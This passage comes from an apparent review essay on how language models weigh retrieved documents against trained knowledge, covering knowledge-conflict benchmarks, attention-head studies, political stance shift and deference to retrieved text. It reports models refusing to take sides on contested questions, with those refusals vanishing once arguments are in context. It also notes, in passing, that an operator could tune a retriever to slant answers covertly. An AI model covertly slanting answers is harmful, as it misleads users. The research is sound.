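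All of this comes from one researcher's study, which used trivia questions, many of them about films and books, and one-sentence assertions instead of articles. Without documents, the models answered only 40 to 62 percent of the questions correctly, so in many cases the false sentence replaced an answer that was already wrong.

### When the user wants the model's own knowledge

Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, used longer passages and questions with more than one defensible answer. They asked each question in several wordings and kept it only if the model consistently gave one answer and rejected the alternative. They then gave the model a passage that agreed with its answer, one that contradicted it plausibly, or one that contradicted it implausibly. For example, if the model's answer was that a boulder from an asteroid impact made the grooves on Phobos, a moon of Mars, the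 plausible contradiction was that Mars's gravity made them, and the implausible one was that a dance party did.

The plausible passages were real texts supporting answers that the original datasets had verified, so a model that followed one could still answer correctly. A language model produced the implausible passages by rewriting the agreeing ones. In one version of the task, Sun and colleagues required the model to answer from the passage alone. In another, it had to ignore the passage and choose the answer that matched its own knowledge.

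On the second task, GPT-5.2 chose its own trained answer 89.2 percent of the time when the passage agreed with it, 71.8 percent when the passage contradicted it implausibly, and 33.7 percent when the contradiction was plausible. Stronger instructions changed the overall scores but not the ordering. On the opposite task, where GPT-5.2 had to rely on the passage alone, its accuracy was about 31 points lower with an implausible passage than with an agreeing one, which suggests that its memory was interfering.

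These results are hard to reconcile with the 6.1 percent that Jeripity Venkata reports for GPT-5.5 under a similar instruction, though the models and tests differ. A full passage from a real source is more persuasive than a bare sentence, and Jeripity Venkata's prompt warned of errors. The questions in *Task Matters* also had a second defensible answer, which makes them more like contested questions. Asking a chatbot to set aside what it has just read is apparently not a reliable way to recover its trained prior on such questions, so a researcher who wants to know the prior has to ask before adding any documents to the context.

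### Confidence in the trained answer

Most of these experiments measure only whether the model follows the document. In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) separated the cases in which it should from those in which it shouldn't. They collected more than 1,200 questions on drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer, and then altered that answer by different amounts. For example, they multiplied most numbers by factors from 0.1 to 10, and changed names slightly, substantially or comically, so that Miami could become Fort Lauderdale or "Miameme".

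One question is about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation, which the reference document lists as 30 mg. Without a document, GPT-4o answered 20 mg. It changed its answer to 30 mg when given the correct document, and to 45 mg when given a document that listed 45 mg. When the document listed 3 mg or 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again.

Over the whole test, GPT-4o adopted the document's answer in 90.3 percent of cases in which only the document was right. It also did so in 60.8 percent of cases in which only its own answer was right. Claude 3 Opus was almost as open to correction, at 90.1 percent, but adopted a wrong document's answer only 31.3 percent of the time. In the terms of the accuracy formula given earlier, the two models had nearly the same *f*₁ and very different *f*₀. The formula needs a small adjustment here, because some replies matched neither source. GPT-4o kept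 its own correct answer in 32.7 percent of cases and Opus in 58.5 percent, and these shares take the place of 1 − *f*₀:

GPT-4o: accuracy = *p* × 0.903 + (1 − *p*) × 0.327

Claude 3 Opus: accuracy = *p* × 0.901 + (1 − *p*) × 0.585

When the document is right in nine out of ten conflicts, the two models score about 85 and 87 percent, so a test on an index with few errors would show little difference between them. When it is right in only two out of ten, they score about 44 and 65 percent.

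Wu and colleagues also found that models followed the document less often when they had been more confident in their unaided answer, as measured by the probability they had assigned to it. For every 10-point rise in that probability, the rate of following the document fell by 1 to 4.5 percentage points, depending on the subject and model. Models often accepted values that were modestly wrong but usually rejected wildly wrong ones. An article that raised CBO's median estimate of job losses from 1.3 million to 2 million would contain a modest error, although *ClashEval* didn't test economic forecasts.

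Confidence affected the results of these tests even with a single document, which is further evidence against a general rule that familiarity doesn't matter in such cases. But the models were from 2024, and many of the altered values were absurd. That also makes it unsafe to conclude from GPT-4o's 60.8 percent and GPT-5.5's 98.4 percent that newer models are more likely to follow a document.

The models did not fully use the information in their own probabilities. Wu and colleagues generated one answer with the document and one without it, then chose the answer whose confidence ranked higher on its own scale. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 61.5 to 75.4 percent, but it also raised the share of all test cases in which the model kept a wrong answer despite a correct document, from 2.1 to 8.5 percent. The method requires access to token probabilities, which not every provider offers.

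### Facts that change and facts in dispute

Confidence is a less obvious guide to whether a model will follow a document when the question is disputed. A model may be unsure because its training text rarely mentioned the subject, or because that text repeated two rival answers many times. *DYNAMICQA* (Marjanović, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether this second kind of uncertainty makes a document more or less likely to change the model's answer.

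Their dataset has 5,689 questions. About 2,500 concern static facts, and about as many concern facts that the researchers classed as changing because editors had altered the relevant Wikidata entry more than once. The remaining 694 concern disputed facts. The researchers found these by searching the edit histories of articles that Wikipedia lists as controversial, looking for words that one editor had replaced and another had restored. They excluded swaps between synonyms and, to filter out vandalism, edits by anonymous users. A language model turned each remaining pair of words into a question with two possible answers, and human annotators checked the results. One question is which ethnic group lactose intolerance most commonly affects.

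For each question, the researchers sampled several answers without a document and several with one, and grouped answers that meant the same thing. They then compared the model's probabilities before and after with a *coherent persuasion score*:

*CP* = (1 / *RU*) × Σ KL(*p*ᵣ, *p*ᵤ)

*R* is the number of groups without the document, *U* is the number with it, and the sum runs over every pair of groups. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another and is zero when they are identical. A high score means the document changed the model's output a lot.

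Dey, Ounis and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Temporal Fact Conflicts in LLMs* (2026) and got scores close to the originals in most cases. The table gives their persuasion scores, followed by the percentage of replies that matched the answer in the supplied document.

| Model | Static facts | Changing facts | Disputed facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 6.86; 84.8% | 6.61; 66.0% | 5.59; 64.6% |
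| Mistral 7B | 5.84; 76.1% | 5.66; 56.6% | 4.06; 62.5% |
| Qwen2 7B | 3.94; 68.5% | 3.38; 50.8% | 3.42; 59.1% |

In all three models, documents had less effect on disputed facts than on static ones. Marjanović and colleagues attribute this to competing answers in the training data, all of which a document has to overcome. Augenstein, a co-author, calls the result counter-intuitive because the facts that least need updating were the easiest to change. The researchers also found that a model's uncertainty, measured by the spread of its sampled answers, did not predict how much a document would influence it. This limits how far the confidence effect in *ClashEval* applies to disputed facts.

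Another possible explanation for the persuasion scores is that a model already gives some probability to both sides of a dispute, so a document for one side has less room to change its output. The match percentages are some evidence against this, since the models also gave the document's answer less often on disputed facts than on static ones. But the documents differed between the categories. Half of those for static and changing facts were Wikipedia snippets with an altered answer, while those for disputed facts contained two versions that editors had written.

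The finding on changing facts is weaker still. Results on another benchmark, MULAN, had shown the opposite, that changing facts are easier to update than static ones. Dey and colleagues applied the persuasion score to MULAN's questions and got the same result as MULAN in all three models. For Llama 2, the scores were 7.12 for changing facts and 5.95 for static ones. Dey and colleagues attribute part of the disagreement to how the two benchmarks label facts. DYNAMICQA counts a fact as changing if editors have revised its Wikidata entry often enough, so it can include the director of a film, which never changes. MULAN uses relations whose correct answer depends on the date.

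MULAN has no disputed facts, so this comparison neither confirms nor undermines the result for disputed facts. Jeripity Venkata tested the broader idea that models are more likely to resist a document when its subject is frequently edited, by counting Wikidata edits for all 450 subjects in the trivia study. Edit counts were unrelated to whether models followed the false sentence, but page views were related. However, edits to a film's entry are probably routine upkeep, so they are a poor measure of how much people dispute who directed it.

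DYNAMICQA is the closest of these experiments to a contested topic, but its disputes come down to a word or a phrase, and it uses small models from 2023 and 2024. It doesn't measure stance shift, which requires questions about opinions. Augenstein adds that experiments with artificial documents exaggerate how often models resist the documents they are given. In the group's tests with real retrieved documents, conflicts with the models' memory and resistance were both less common, though a document's style and origin also affected whether models used it.

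### Inside the network

Some researchers have looked for the parts of a model that favour the document or the trained answer. Most language models are transformers, which pass a text through a stack of layers. Each token has a list of numbers, and every layer adds to their values. Within a layer, *attention heads* carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. A *feed-forward layer* then processes each token's numbers separately. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's numbers into probabilities for the next token.

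Suppose a prompt contains "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question about Poland's capital. Some attention heads can carry "London" forward, while other heads and the feed-forward layers can add information that makes "Warsaw" more likely. Both contributions go into the same list of numbers, and the answer depends on which has the greater effect on the final probabilities.

Yu and colleagues (2023) identified heads that promote the answer in the context and heads that promote the memorized one, in experiments that Fouilhé and colleagues repeated. Jin and colleagues (2024) drew a similar distinction between "context heads" and "memory heads". According to Sun and colleagues' review, Jin's team then developed a method that steers the model towards one source by removing or altering the heads responsible for a conflict. Jeripity Venkata notes that these names describe what a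 head mainly does, and that it may do other things too.

Jeripity Venkata also summarises ReDeEP (2025), a study that traced unsupported answers in retrieval systems to two faults. In one, attention heads that should copy from the document fail to retain its information while the model writes. In the other, feed-forward layers add so much memorized material that it displaces the document's. Interventions on these components provided evidence that both faults contribute to unsupported answers.

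Later work suggests that the division between context heads and memory heads is less stable. According to Fouilhé and colleagues, Li and colleagues (2025) found that the two can exchange roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict. Altering one head therefore may not move a model reliably towards either source, and the effects of altering several don't simply add up. A head that favours the document when the context is one false sentence may not favour it when the context is a fluent passage.

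It is also uncertain where models store memorized facts. Augenstein's group found that they could remove most of the neurons in the feed-forward layers of the models they studied without changing the predictions much. This counts against the common assumption that those layers hold most of a model's knowledge. Augenstein suggests that attention weights may store some of it too.

Fouilhé and colleagues examined where in the network one answer becomes clearly more probable than the other. After each layer, they converted the model's intermediate numbers into token probabilities, as if that layer were the last, and compared the two candidate answers. In every model family they tested, a clear gap appeared only in the second half of the network. Before that, the outcome was either still undecided or not detectable by this method.

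Small changes to a prompt can have large effects. Fouilhé and colleagues kept the model and the false statement fixed and changed only the form of the question, for example from a plain question to a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of". In Qwen3-14B, that change alone altered the share of memorized answers by 95 percentage points. If the answer depends on a sum of many contributions, that helps explain the effect, because a new phrasing can shift the sum enough to change the answer while the evidence stays the same.

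The studies of attention heads trace how "London" or "Warsaw" reaches the output, but none identifies a component that checks which answer is true, so they don't explain how a model could tell a good document from a bad one. They also deal with answers of a word or two. A reply about California's minimum wage is hundreds of tokens long, and the model draws on both its context and its parameters for each token.

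## Questions of opinion: how far retrieved arguments move a model

To measure stance shift, researchers give a model arguments for one or both sides of a question, such as whether a state should raise its minimum wage, and count how often its choice changes. This differs from testing a model with a false sentence about a film director, because a well-informed model could reject an article's conclusion without disputing any of its facts.

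### Arguments on 107 issues

Triedman and Shmatikov (2025) built their benchmark, MillStone, from 107 debates on ProCon, an Encyclopedia Britannica website that sets out arguments on American controversies. The topics range from gun control and abortion to whether golf is a sport. ProCon supplied 517 arguments in favour and 498 against, all written by people who weren't trying to influence a language model. MillStone puts these arguments directly into the model's context, so it tests how a model uses documents after a search has found them.

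ProCon's questions are often worded in a way that favours one answer. "Is a vegetarian diet better for us and society?", for example, suggests the answer is yes. Triedman and Shmatikov had Gemini 2.0 Flash turn each question into a choice between two positions, in this case that a vegetarian diet is beneficial or that it is not. They used six wordings, made up of three pairs in which only the order of the positions differs. This precaution is sensible because wording alone can change which side a model takes. When *Framing the Narrative* (2026) swapped the contested terms in a question without changing its substance, open-weight models changed sides in 16.9 percent of the matched pairs and closed models in 4.2 percent.

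Each model answered after receiving no arguments, arguments for one side only, three arguments for one side and one for the other, or equal numbers for both. Five models received 105,930 prompts each, covering all 107 issues. Four more (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Grok 3 and Grok 3 mini) received prompts on only ten issues, on which the first five disagreed strongly.

Models often had a firm answer before they saw any argument. In 222 of the 575 combinations of model and issue, or 38.6 percent, the model took the same side at least 95 percent of the time. All five fully tested models always answered that AI is good for society. On other issues they differed widely. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B always chose to keep the American penny, and Claude Opus 4 almost never did.

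Some of this firmness probably comes from the instruction to choose. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined what six newer models write about 107 issues in the 2026 Swedish election. On 77 issues, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent. Grok was more one-sided, and on 50 issues most of its texts supported the proposition.

### Scoring open-mindedness

Triedman and Shmatikov combine the shifts into an "open-mindedness" score from 0 to 100. For one issue, the score is:

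score = (100 / 9) × Σ *w* × |*p* − *p*₀| × *flip*

Here *p*₀ is the share of replies on the "pro" side when the model is given no arguments, and *p* is the share when it is given them. *Flip* is 1 if the model's most common answer has changed and 0 otherwise. The sum runs over the conditions with arguments. The weight *w* is 3 for a balanced set, 2 for a three-to-one set and 1 for a one-sided set, so a model scores more for changing sides when the arguments are less one-sided. The largest possible sum is 9, because the three-to-one and one-sided sets each come in a pro and a con version.

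Suppose that a model gives the pro answer 67 percent of the time without arguments, and 14 percent of the time when three of the four arguments are against. The pro share has changed by 0.53, the weight is 2 and the most common answer has flipped:

|0.14 − 0.67| × 2 × 1 = 1.06

If no other condition flips the answer, the score for that issue is 1.06 ÷ 9 × 100, or about 11.8. This calculation uses the pro share throughout, as the paper's worked example does. The paper's formal definition instead uses the share of the most common answer, which would compare 0.86 with 0.67 and make this reversal look small.

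The score ignores any shift that doesn't reverse a model's position, such as a fall from 100 to 55 percent pro. Its scale is also misleading, because no sensible model could come near 100. A model that started every issue at 100 percent pro and then always sided with the majority of the arguments would score only 33, since it would flip only when most of the arguments were against its position. The five fully tested models scored between 5.2 and 7.1, which is low even compared with 33 but much less negligible than it looks on a scale of 100.

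Grok 3 scored highest on the ten contested issues, at 10.58, 39.2 percent above the median. Claude Opus 4 came first on the full set, but its frequent refusals may have raised its score. The benchmark treats a refusal as a third kind of answer, so a model that first refuses and then picks a side counts as having changed its answer. On the ten contested issues, which exclude those it mostly refused, Opus 4 scored close to the median.

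Shifts on single issues are easier to interpret. Claude 3.5 Haiku was evenly split on whether to remove historic statues. Given only arguments for removal, it supported removal every time, and given only arguments against, it opposed removal 97.2 percent of the time. A single dissenting argument weakened the shift against removal much more than the shift towards it. With three arguments to one, Haiku supported removal in 93.3 percent of replies when the majority favoured it, but opposed removal in only 59.4 percent when the majority was against.

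Llama 3.1 405B reacted even more strongly to a dissenting argument about the Affordable Care Act, the American health insurance law of 2010. Given only arguments against the act, it gave the anti-ACA answer 100 percent of the time. Adding one argument in favour cut that to 6.7 percent, although the opposing arguments still outnumbered it, so the answer plainly did not depend only on how many arguments each side had. If Llama's training already inclined it towards the law, one supporting argument may have been enough to restore that answer, and a lone argument for a view it had never favoured might do much less. This is the most extreme case in the paper, but for eight of the nine models, a single argument moved answers by more than 50 points on at least one issue.

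Models also tend to respond to the same arguments. The median correlation between two models' responses was 0.722 within a model family and 0.511 across families. Gemini 2.0 Flash was the exception, with correlations between 0 and 0.17.

### Arguments that fail or backfire

Every fully tested model had some issues on which even one-sided arguments did not change its answers. On others, the answers moved away from the position argued for. Llama 3.1 8B's answers became 12.2 points more favourable to a TikTok ban after it received only arguments against one. Most of these shifts were tiny, though. Haiku's 13 cases averaged 1.1 points, or about one reply in 90, which could easily be chance.

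Claude Opus 4 had 26 backward shifts, probably because of its refusals. Without arguments, it declined to choose in 83.3 percent of replies on gun control, 74.4 percent on reparations for slavery and 37.8 percent on abortion. It stopped refusing when the context included any arguments, even a balanced set. When refusals become choices, both sides can gain, including the side that the arguments oppose.

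Triedman and Shmatikov suspect that Anthropic trained Opus 4 to stay out of such disputes. If so, the training did not carry over to prompts that contained arguments. *Fairness-Aware Retrieval Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Zhao, Efthymiou and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in two small open models. Gemma 2 9B refused 89 percent of political questions without documents and 15.5 percent with one document, while Mistral 7B's refusal rate fell from 65.5 percent to zero. A developer who tests a chatbot's restraint with search off could therefore misjudge how it behaves with search on.

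Newer versions have replaced all nine of MillStone's models. Several tests from 2026 cover more recent models, but they vary the user or the prompt instead of the documents. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) ran 7,500 conversations with six deployed systems and assigned the user's politics at random. On abortion, GPT answered everyone and mirrored each user's position, while Gemma refused everyone. Claude answered strongly conservative users 35 percent of the time and hardly anyone else. Refusal in newer systems can therefore still depend on the context, at least on information about the user.

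An argument's effect may also depend on who makes it. In *User Attributes and Political Ideology Shape LLM Receptiveness in Online Political Debates* (2026), models were more receptive to left-leaning users than to right-leaning ones, and the gap remained when the researchers varied the user's stance separately from the user's politics. Training the models on different political material could substantially change which users they were more receptive to. The advantage for left-leaning users may not extend to articles from left-leaning newspapers, since a model may treat a document differently from a user's message.

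Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues (2026) tried five prompting techniques on nine models and 24 political issues in *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models*. Some stances changed with the technique and others stayed the same throughout, a mixture also seen in MillStone.

### How the model's lean and the retriever's lean combine

In MillStone, the researchers chose the arguments. In a working system, a retriever chooses the documents, and it may have its own political lean. Kim and colleagues model the whole system's lean as *R* = *s* × *E* + *L* + *ε*, where *E* is the documents' lean, *s* is the sensitivity to that lean, *L* is the model's own lean and *ε* is the remainder. Negative values indicate a liberal lean.

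They tested it on 200 political questions, each with one liberal and one conservative answer. For each question, the retriever fetched one document from a collection of news articles, social media posts and congressional newsletters. GPT-4o mini classified each document's political leaning. In a small trial, its labels matched those of human annotators 60 percent of the time, and the annotators agreed with each other only 64 percent of the time, so *E* is a rough measure.

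Llama 3.1 8B leaned −0.85 on its own, and the retriever's documents leaned −0.43. If the two simply added up, the system would be at least as liberal as the model alone. In fact it leaned −0.50. The remainder must therefore be positive:

*ε* = *R* − *L* − *s* × *E* = −0.50 + 0.85 + 0.43*s* = 0.35 + 0.43*s*

For any sensitivity between zero and one, this gives a remainder of 0.35 to 0.78, which is too large to dismiss as noise.

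Finding the sensitivity requires retrievers with different leans. Kim and colleagues trained 60 variants of theirs to favour conservative documents to different degrees, then connected 20 of them to each of six models. When they plotted the system's lean against the retriever's, the points fell close to a straight line, and the slope of that line is *s*. The paper shows the slopes only as graphs, but it gives the retriever lean at which each system's answers balance. For Llama 3.1 8B that point is +0.40. As the retriever moved from −0.43 to +0.40, the system moved from −0.50 to zero:

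*s* ≈ 0.50 ÷ 0.83 ≈ 0.60

This makes the remainder about +0.61. The table repeats the calculation for the other models with a published balance point. The last two columns are estimates because they assume the original retriever's result lies exactly on the fitted line.

| Model | Lean alone (*L*) | Lean with a document (*R*) | Retriever lean that balances the answers | Sensitivity (*s*) | Remainder (*ε*) |
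|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.85 | −0.50 | +0.40 | 0.60 | +0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −0.89 | −0.50 | +0.11 | 0.93 | +0.79 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | −0.81 | −0.47 | +0.04 | 1.00 | +0.77 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.81 | −0.52 | +0.53 | 0.54 | +0.52 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.00 | −0.02 | −0.22 | 0.10 | +0.02 |

### Passing on a stance or weakening the prior

Kim and colleagues attribute the remainder to extraneous factors such as the quality and relevance of documents. The table suggests a simpler explanation. The remainder is large where the model has a strong lean and high sensitivity, and close to zero for Gemma, which has neither. That is what one would expect if a document's stance replaced part of the trained lean instead of being added to it. Suppose that a model takes the document's side on a share *s* of the questions and keeps its trained answer on the rest. The system's lean is then a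 weighted average:

*R* = *s* × *E* + (1 − *s*) × *L*

In this version, most of what Kim and colleagues call the remainder is the part of the model's own lean that the retrieved text displaces. The weighted average fits the results fairly well. With a retriever that leans neither way, it predicts −0.34 for Llama 3.1 8B, while the fitted line gives about −0.24. The gap is smaller for the other four models.

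The Llama models' lines are steep, so their retrieved documents do pass on a stance, and in the 405B model they seem to displace almost all of the trained prior. If documents only weakened the prior, for example by making the model more cautious, the system's lean would be the same whichever side the retriever favoured, and the line would be flat. Gemma's line is nearly flat, but Gemma had no lean for the documents to weaken.

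Models with little slant of their own provide a cleaner test, because there is little to weaken. In *Evaluating the Effect of Retrieval Augmentation on Social Biases*, Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala (2025) asked 16 models questions about people in short scenes. In one, a man and a woman are late for a board meeting, and the question is which of them was the secretary. The right answer is that the scene doesn't give enough information to tell. They scored gender bias from −100 to 100, with zero meaning no preference between the stereotype and its opposite. After retrieving ten stereotyped statements, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5 72B went from −0.45 to 12.21, and OpenAI's o4-mini from 2.12 to 9.67. Both models started near zero, so the documents must have supplied most of that bias.

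Statements that reversed the stereotype lowered the score in most models, though not in o4-mini. Retrieved statements had much less effect when the scene made clear who the secretary was. If political questions work the same way, a slanted document will have the most influence when the other evidence doesn't settle the answer.

Kim and colleagues told the models to choose the best answer when there was no document, but to choose the best answer "based on the CONTEXT" when there was one. Part of the slopes may come from this added phrase, since instructions about which source to use had a very large effect in Jeripity Venkata's trivia experiment. Kim and colleagues suggest that the largest Llama is more sensitive because large models follow instructions better. A chatbot without such an instruction might stay closer to its prior.

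### Several documents at once

Search tools usually give a model more than one document. Zhao and colleagues extended the equation by giving each position in the context its own weight:

*R* = *w*₁*E*₁ + *w*₂*E*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*E*ₖ + *L* + *ε*

*E*₁ is the lean of the documents placed first, averaged over all the questions, and *w*₁ is the model's sensitivity to the first position. To estimate the weights, the researchers controlled how often a liberal or a conservative document appeared in each position. They fitted the equation to four fifths of the combinations and predicted the rest. For political questions, the predictions accounted for 90 to 99 percent of the variation in four small open models.

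Documents at the start of the context had the most influence on Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, while influence was spread more evenly across documents for Qwen2.5 7B. Each document had less influence as the number of documents rose from two to five. For some models, then, reordering the same search results can affect the stance of the answer.

Most of the change in a model's lean came with the first document, and adding more didn't consistently reduce it further. With a balanced collection and an almost balanced retriever, Qwen's lean was −0.80 with no documents, −0.32 with one and −0.42 with five. Llama's was −0.72, −0.30 and −0.25.

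Giving Mistral one document roughly halved the liberal lean of its answers and nearly tripled their number. Its overall score still became more liberal, moving from −0.225 without documents to −0.32 with one, because Zhao and colleagues count a refusal as zero and Mistral refused 65.5 percent of the questions when it had no documents. Among the questions it did answer without documents, its average score was −0.225 ÷ 0.345, or about −0.65.

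These weights probably overstate the influence of a real article. The documents were short political statements from a collection that also seems to have supplied the answer choices, so a model could sometimes succeed by matching statements. The prompt again included an instruction to answer from the context. Kim and colleagues avoided the matching problem by drawing documents and answers from different collections.

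### A small retriever against a large model

Because the lines are straight, an operator can offset a model's lean by tuning the retriever to lean the opposite way. Kim and colleagues did this by training a retriever to treat conservative documents as good matches for a political query and liberal ones as bad matches. The retriever has 109 million parameters, but it could balance the answers of a model with 405 billion.

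How far a retriever must lean to balance a model's own lean depends on how readily the model follows documents, and a bigger model may do so more readily. Llama 3.1 405B followed its documents so closely that a retriever lean of +0.04 was enough, while Llama 3.1 8B needed +0.40 and Mistral +0.53. Qwen2 7B had such a strong liberal lean and such low sensitivity to documents that no retriever could balance it.

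In most of these systems, answers still leaned left when the retriever was even-handed. An operator who wants balanced answers would therefore have to supply right-leaning documents, which may be less relevant. When scored from 0 to 1 on the relevance of the top result, the original retriever got 0.526, and the ones retrained to balance the answers got between 0.481 and 0.526. Kim and colleagues also tried picking at random from the top few documents, but this had no noticeable effect because most of those also leaned liberal. Shifting the query's numerical representation towards the word "republican" changed the results, but it usually reduced their relevance much more than retraining did.

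A retriever setting that balances one model can slant another. By the estimates in the table, the retriever that balances Llama 3.1 8B would give Llama 3.1 405B a conservative lean of about +0.36. A company that upgraded its model but kept its retriever would unintentionally introduce a new slant. Changing the documents slightly was less of a problem in Kim and colleagues' tests, where a retriever that balanced the answers on an evenly split collection still did so after small shifts in the mix.

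Equal numbers of liberal and conservative answers may not be the right target. Zhao and colleagues say this target makes sense for their specially balanced questions, not for questions in general. If better studies supported one side of a factual dispute, a retriever tuned for equal numbers would hide some of that evidence. The operator could also tune the retriever to produce a slant as easily as to remove one, and users would see only ordinary-looking sources. *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) tries to balance the retrieved set itself to counter deliberately one-sided documents.

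### Similar wording and actual agreement

In *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis*, Salari, Nunes Delfino and colleagues (2026) studied free-form answers, whereas MillStone and the political retrieval experiments gave models two options to choose from. They collected about 1,100 academic articles on COVID-19, some of which promoted disputed treatments such as hydroxychloroquine. They then used a statistical analysis of which words tend to appear together to divide the articles into several "discourses", or patterns of vocabulary and emphasis.

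Four models answered questions with and without passages from one of these discourses. The researchers converted the answers and the source articles into numerical representations and measured how similar they were, with 1 as the maximum. Retrieval raised the average similarity from 0.80 to 0.87 for articles endorsing disputed treatments and from 0.73 to 0.83 for articles on the pandemic's psychological effects. For articles on research ethics, it stayed at 0.78.

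Salari and colleagues conclude that the models' answers align with the ideology of the retrieved texts, but their similarity measure can't establish this. An answer that rejects a drug uses much of the same vocabulary as an article that promotes it. In one of their examples, Gemini 2.0 Flash answered without documents that the evidence does not support hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin. Its answers on such topics still had a similarity of about 0.8 to the articles promoting these drugs. When the researchers described the discourse to Gemini and told it to reflect that discourse, still without documents, it answered that the combination had "shown promise", yet the average similarity fell slightly. A measure of agreement should have risen, though one example doesn't settle the matter because the averages cover several questions.

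In a follow-up, *How Temperature Shapes Ideological Discourse in Retrieval-Augmented Generation?*, Salari, Amamou and colleagues (2026) varied the sampling temperature, which controls how random the choice of words is. At every setting, answers with retrieval resembled the source articles more than answers without it. Telling GPT-4o mini to stay neutral reduced the resemblance, more in vocabulary than in meaning. The researchers acknowledge that similarity may not be enough to measure ideology and that human readers may need to check the answers.

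The two studies provide evidence that retrieved texts affect which terms and themes appear in a long answer, which could still influence readers. But one retrieval prompt instructed the models to use only the retrieved passages, and another instructed them to reflect the discourse, so some resemblance to those texts was inevitable. The experiments also don't show how often retrieving an article in favour of a disputed treatment led a model to endorse it.

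### The trained lean in sentences the source doesn't support

A model may also add claims that its document doesn't contain. In *Directional Hallucinations*, Wang, Cunningham and colleagues (2026) tested whether those additions match the document's political leaning or the model's, using 21,727 American political news articles from 2012 to 2022 that experts had labelled left, centre or right. They gave four models each article with a question about it and an instruction to answer only from the text.

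An automatic checker compared each sentence of the answers with the article and flagged those that the article contradicted or did not support. The share of flagged sentences ranged from 7.8 percent for GPT-4o mini to 21.3 percent for DeepSeek 7B. A second program classified the flagged sentences as left-leaning or right-leaning. When the source article leaned right, the program classified 63.2 percent of the flagged sentences as left-leaning, with a range of 60.3 to 65.5 percent across the four models.

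If the article had determined which way these sentences leaned, most would have leaned right. Wang and colleagues conclude that models fill gaps with material from their training, which pulls their answers to the left. This fits the left-leaning priors that other researchers have measured, but the conclusion depends heavily on the classifier.

The classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy that counts both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.74 out of 1, so roughly one label in four was wrong. That score was for whole articles, and single sentences contain much less information. The classifier also had no neutral category, so it had to assign even a plain statement about the date of a vote to one side or the other.

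Wang and colleagues argue that random mistakes would pull the result towards 50 percent, so their finding would be an underestimate. This is correct if the classifier is equally accurate on both sides. With 74 percent accuracy on each, an observed figure of 63.2 percent would mean that about 78 percent of the sentences really leaned left. But if the classifier recognised 87 percent of left-leaning sentences and only 61 percent of right-leaning ones, its average accuracy would still be 74 percent, and it would label about 63 percent of the sentences as left-leaning even if they were evenly divided. Wang and colleagues accept that they can't fully rule out such a difference. Classifying the sentences that the articles did support would be a useful check, because a classifier that tilted left would put too many of those on the left as well.

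The models' uncertainty provides some separate evidence. Wang and colleagues measured it as entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next words. Entropy was about twice as high in unsupported sentences as in supported ones, which suggests the models were guessing. For DeepSeek and Llama 3 8B, the classifier was more likely to label an unsupported sentence left-leaning if its entropy was higher. A constant bias in the classifier would not produce that pattern, although a difference in topics might. Mistral showed no such link, and the researchers could not run a comparable test on GPT-4o mini.

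Even at face value, the effect on a whole answer is modest. In GPT-4o mini's answers about right-leaning articles, about 5% of sentences were unsupported and classed as left-leaning, and 3% were unsupported and classed as right-leaning. This method counts only what a model adds to an article, so it would miss any slant in what the model leaves out.

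## Deference to retrieved text: which sources a model believes

*Deference to retrieved text*, also known as sycophancy toward context, means adopting what a retrieved document says without weighing its reliability. A deferential model would give the same answer whether the claim came from a careful study or an anonymous post. A model that changes its answer after reading an article is not necessarily deferring, because it may have judged the article well.

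Two other failings can look like deference. Sycophancy is agreement with what the user seems to believe, like the shift Törnberg and Schimmel saw when a user claimed to be a Republican. Obedience to hidden instructions, which security researchers call indirect prompt injection, happens when a model follows a command in a page, such as an order to recommend a product. A model can defer to an article that gives a false employment figure even if the user expresses no opinion and the article contains no command.

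A model that answers only from a document because a developer told it to isn't deferring to the document, which complicates many experiments on context-following. But Sun and colleagues found that telling GPT-5.2 not to rely on a document didn't reliably stop it from following the document.

### When it is reasonable to follow a document

Bayes' rule, the standard account of how evidence should change a degree of belief, provides a benchmark. It multiplies the odds on a claim by the source's *likelihood ratio*:

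odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability that the source would report what it does if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it would do so if the claim is false. Suppose a model is 90 percent sure that California's law reduced fast-food employment, which means odds of 9 to 1. It then retrieves an article denying this, and such an article is five times as likely to appear if the claim is false as if it is true. The likelihood ratio is 1/5:

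9 × 1/5 = 1.8, and 1.8 ÷ (1 + 1.8) ≈ 64 percent

A model that is confident enough in its answer should become less certain after reading an article that contradicts it, but keep the answer. A model that started at 70 percent should fall to about 32 percent after reading the same article and change its answer. So a researcher can't identify deference from a context-following rate without also knowing how sure the model was and how reliable the source is.

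Five such articles, each based on an independent investigation, would multiply the odds by 1/5 five times and leave the model 0.3 percent sure. If four of the five were reprints of the first, the model should still be 64 percent sure, because the reprints would appear whether or not the first article was correct. Many real cases fall in between. Two economists who separately analyse the same payroll data provide more evidence than one, but less than two who use different data.

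This standard applies only to factual claims, including those within an argument about policy.

Models meet the rule's most basic requirement. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) found that evidence for the correct answer raised confidence in that answer for every model and dataset it tested. The size of the change is harder to get right. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, describe a model's response with an extra term:

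log(odds after) = *w* × log(odds before) + *t*

Here *t* is the push from the new evidence, and *w* is the weight the model gives to its own prior. Bayes' rule requires *w* to be 1. On arithmetic problems, it was between 0.20 and 0.65 in all nine models measured. With those weights, a model that valued the article in the example correctly would be only 24 to 45 percent sure of its original answer, and would wrongly change it. The models gave their prior more weight when a user stated a new value than when a tool reported the same value, so sycophancy toward the user doesn't fully explain deference to tools.

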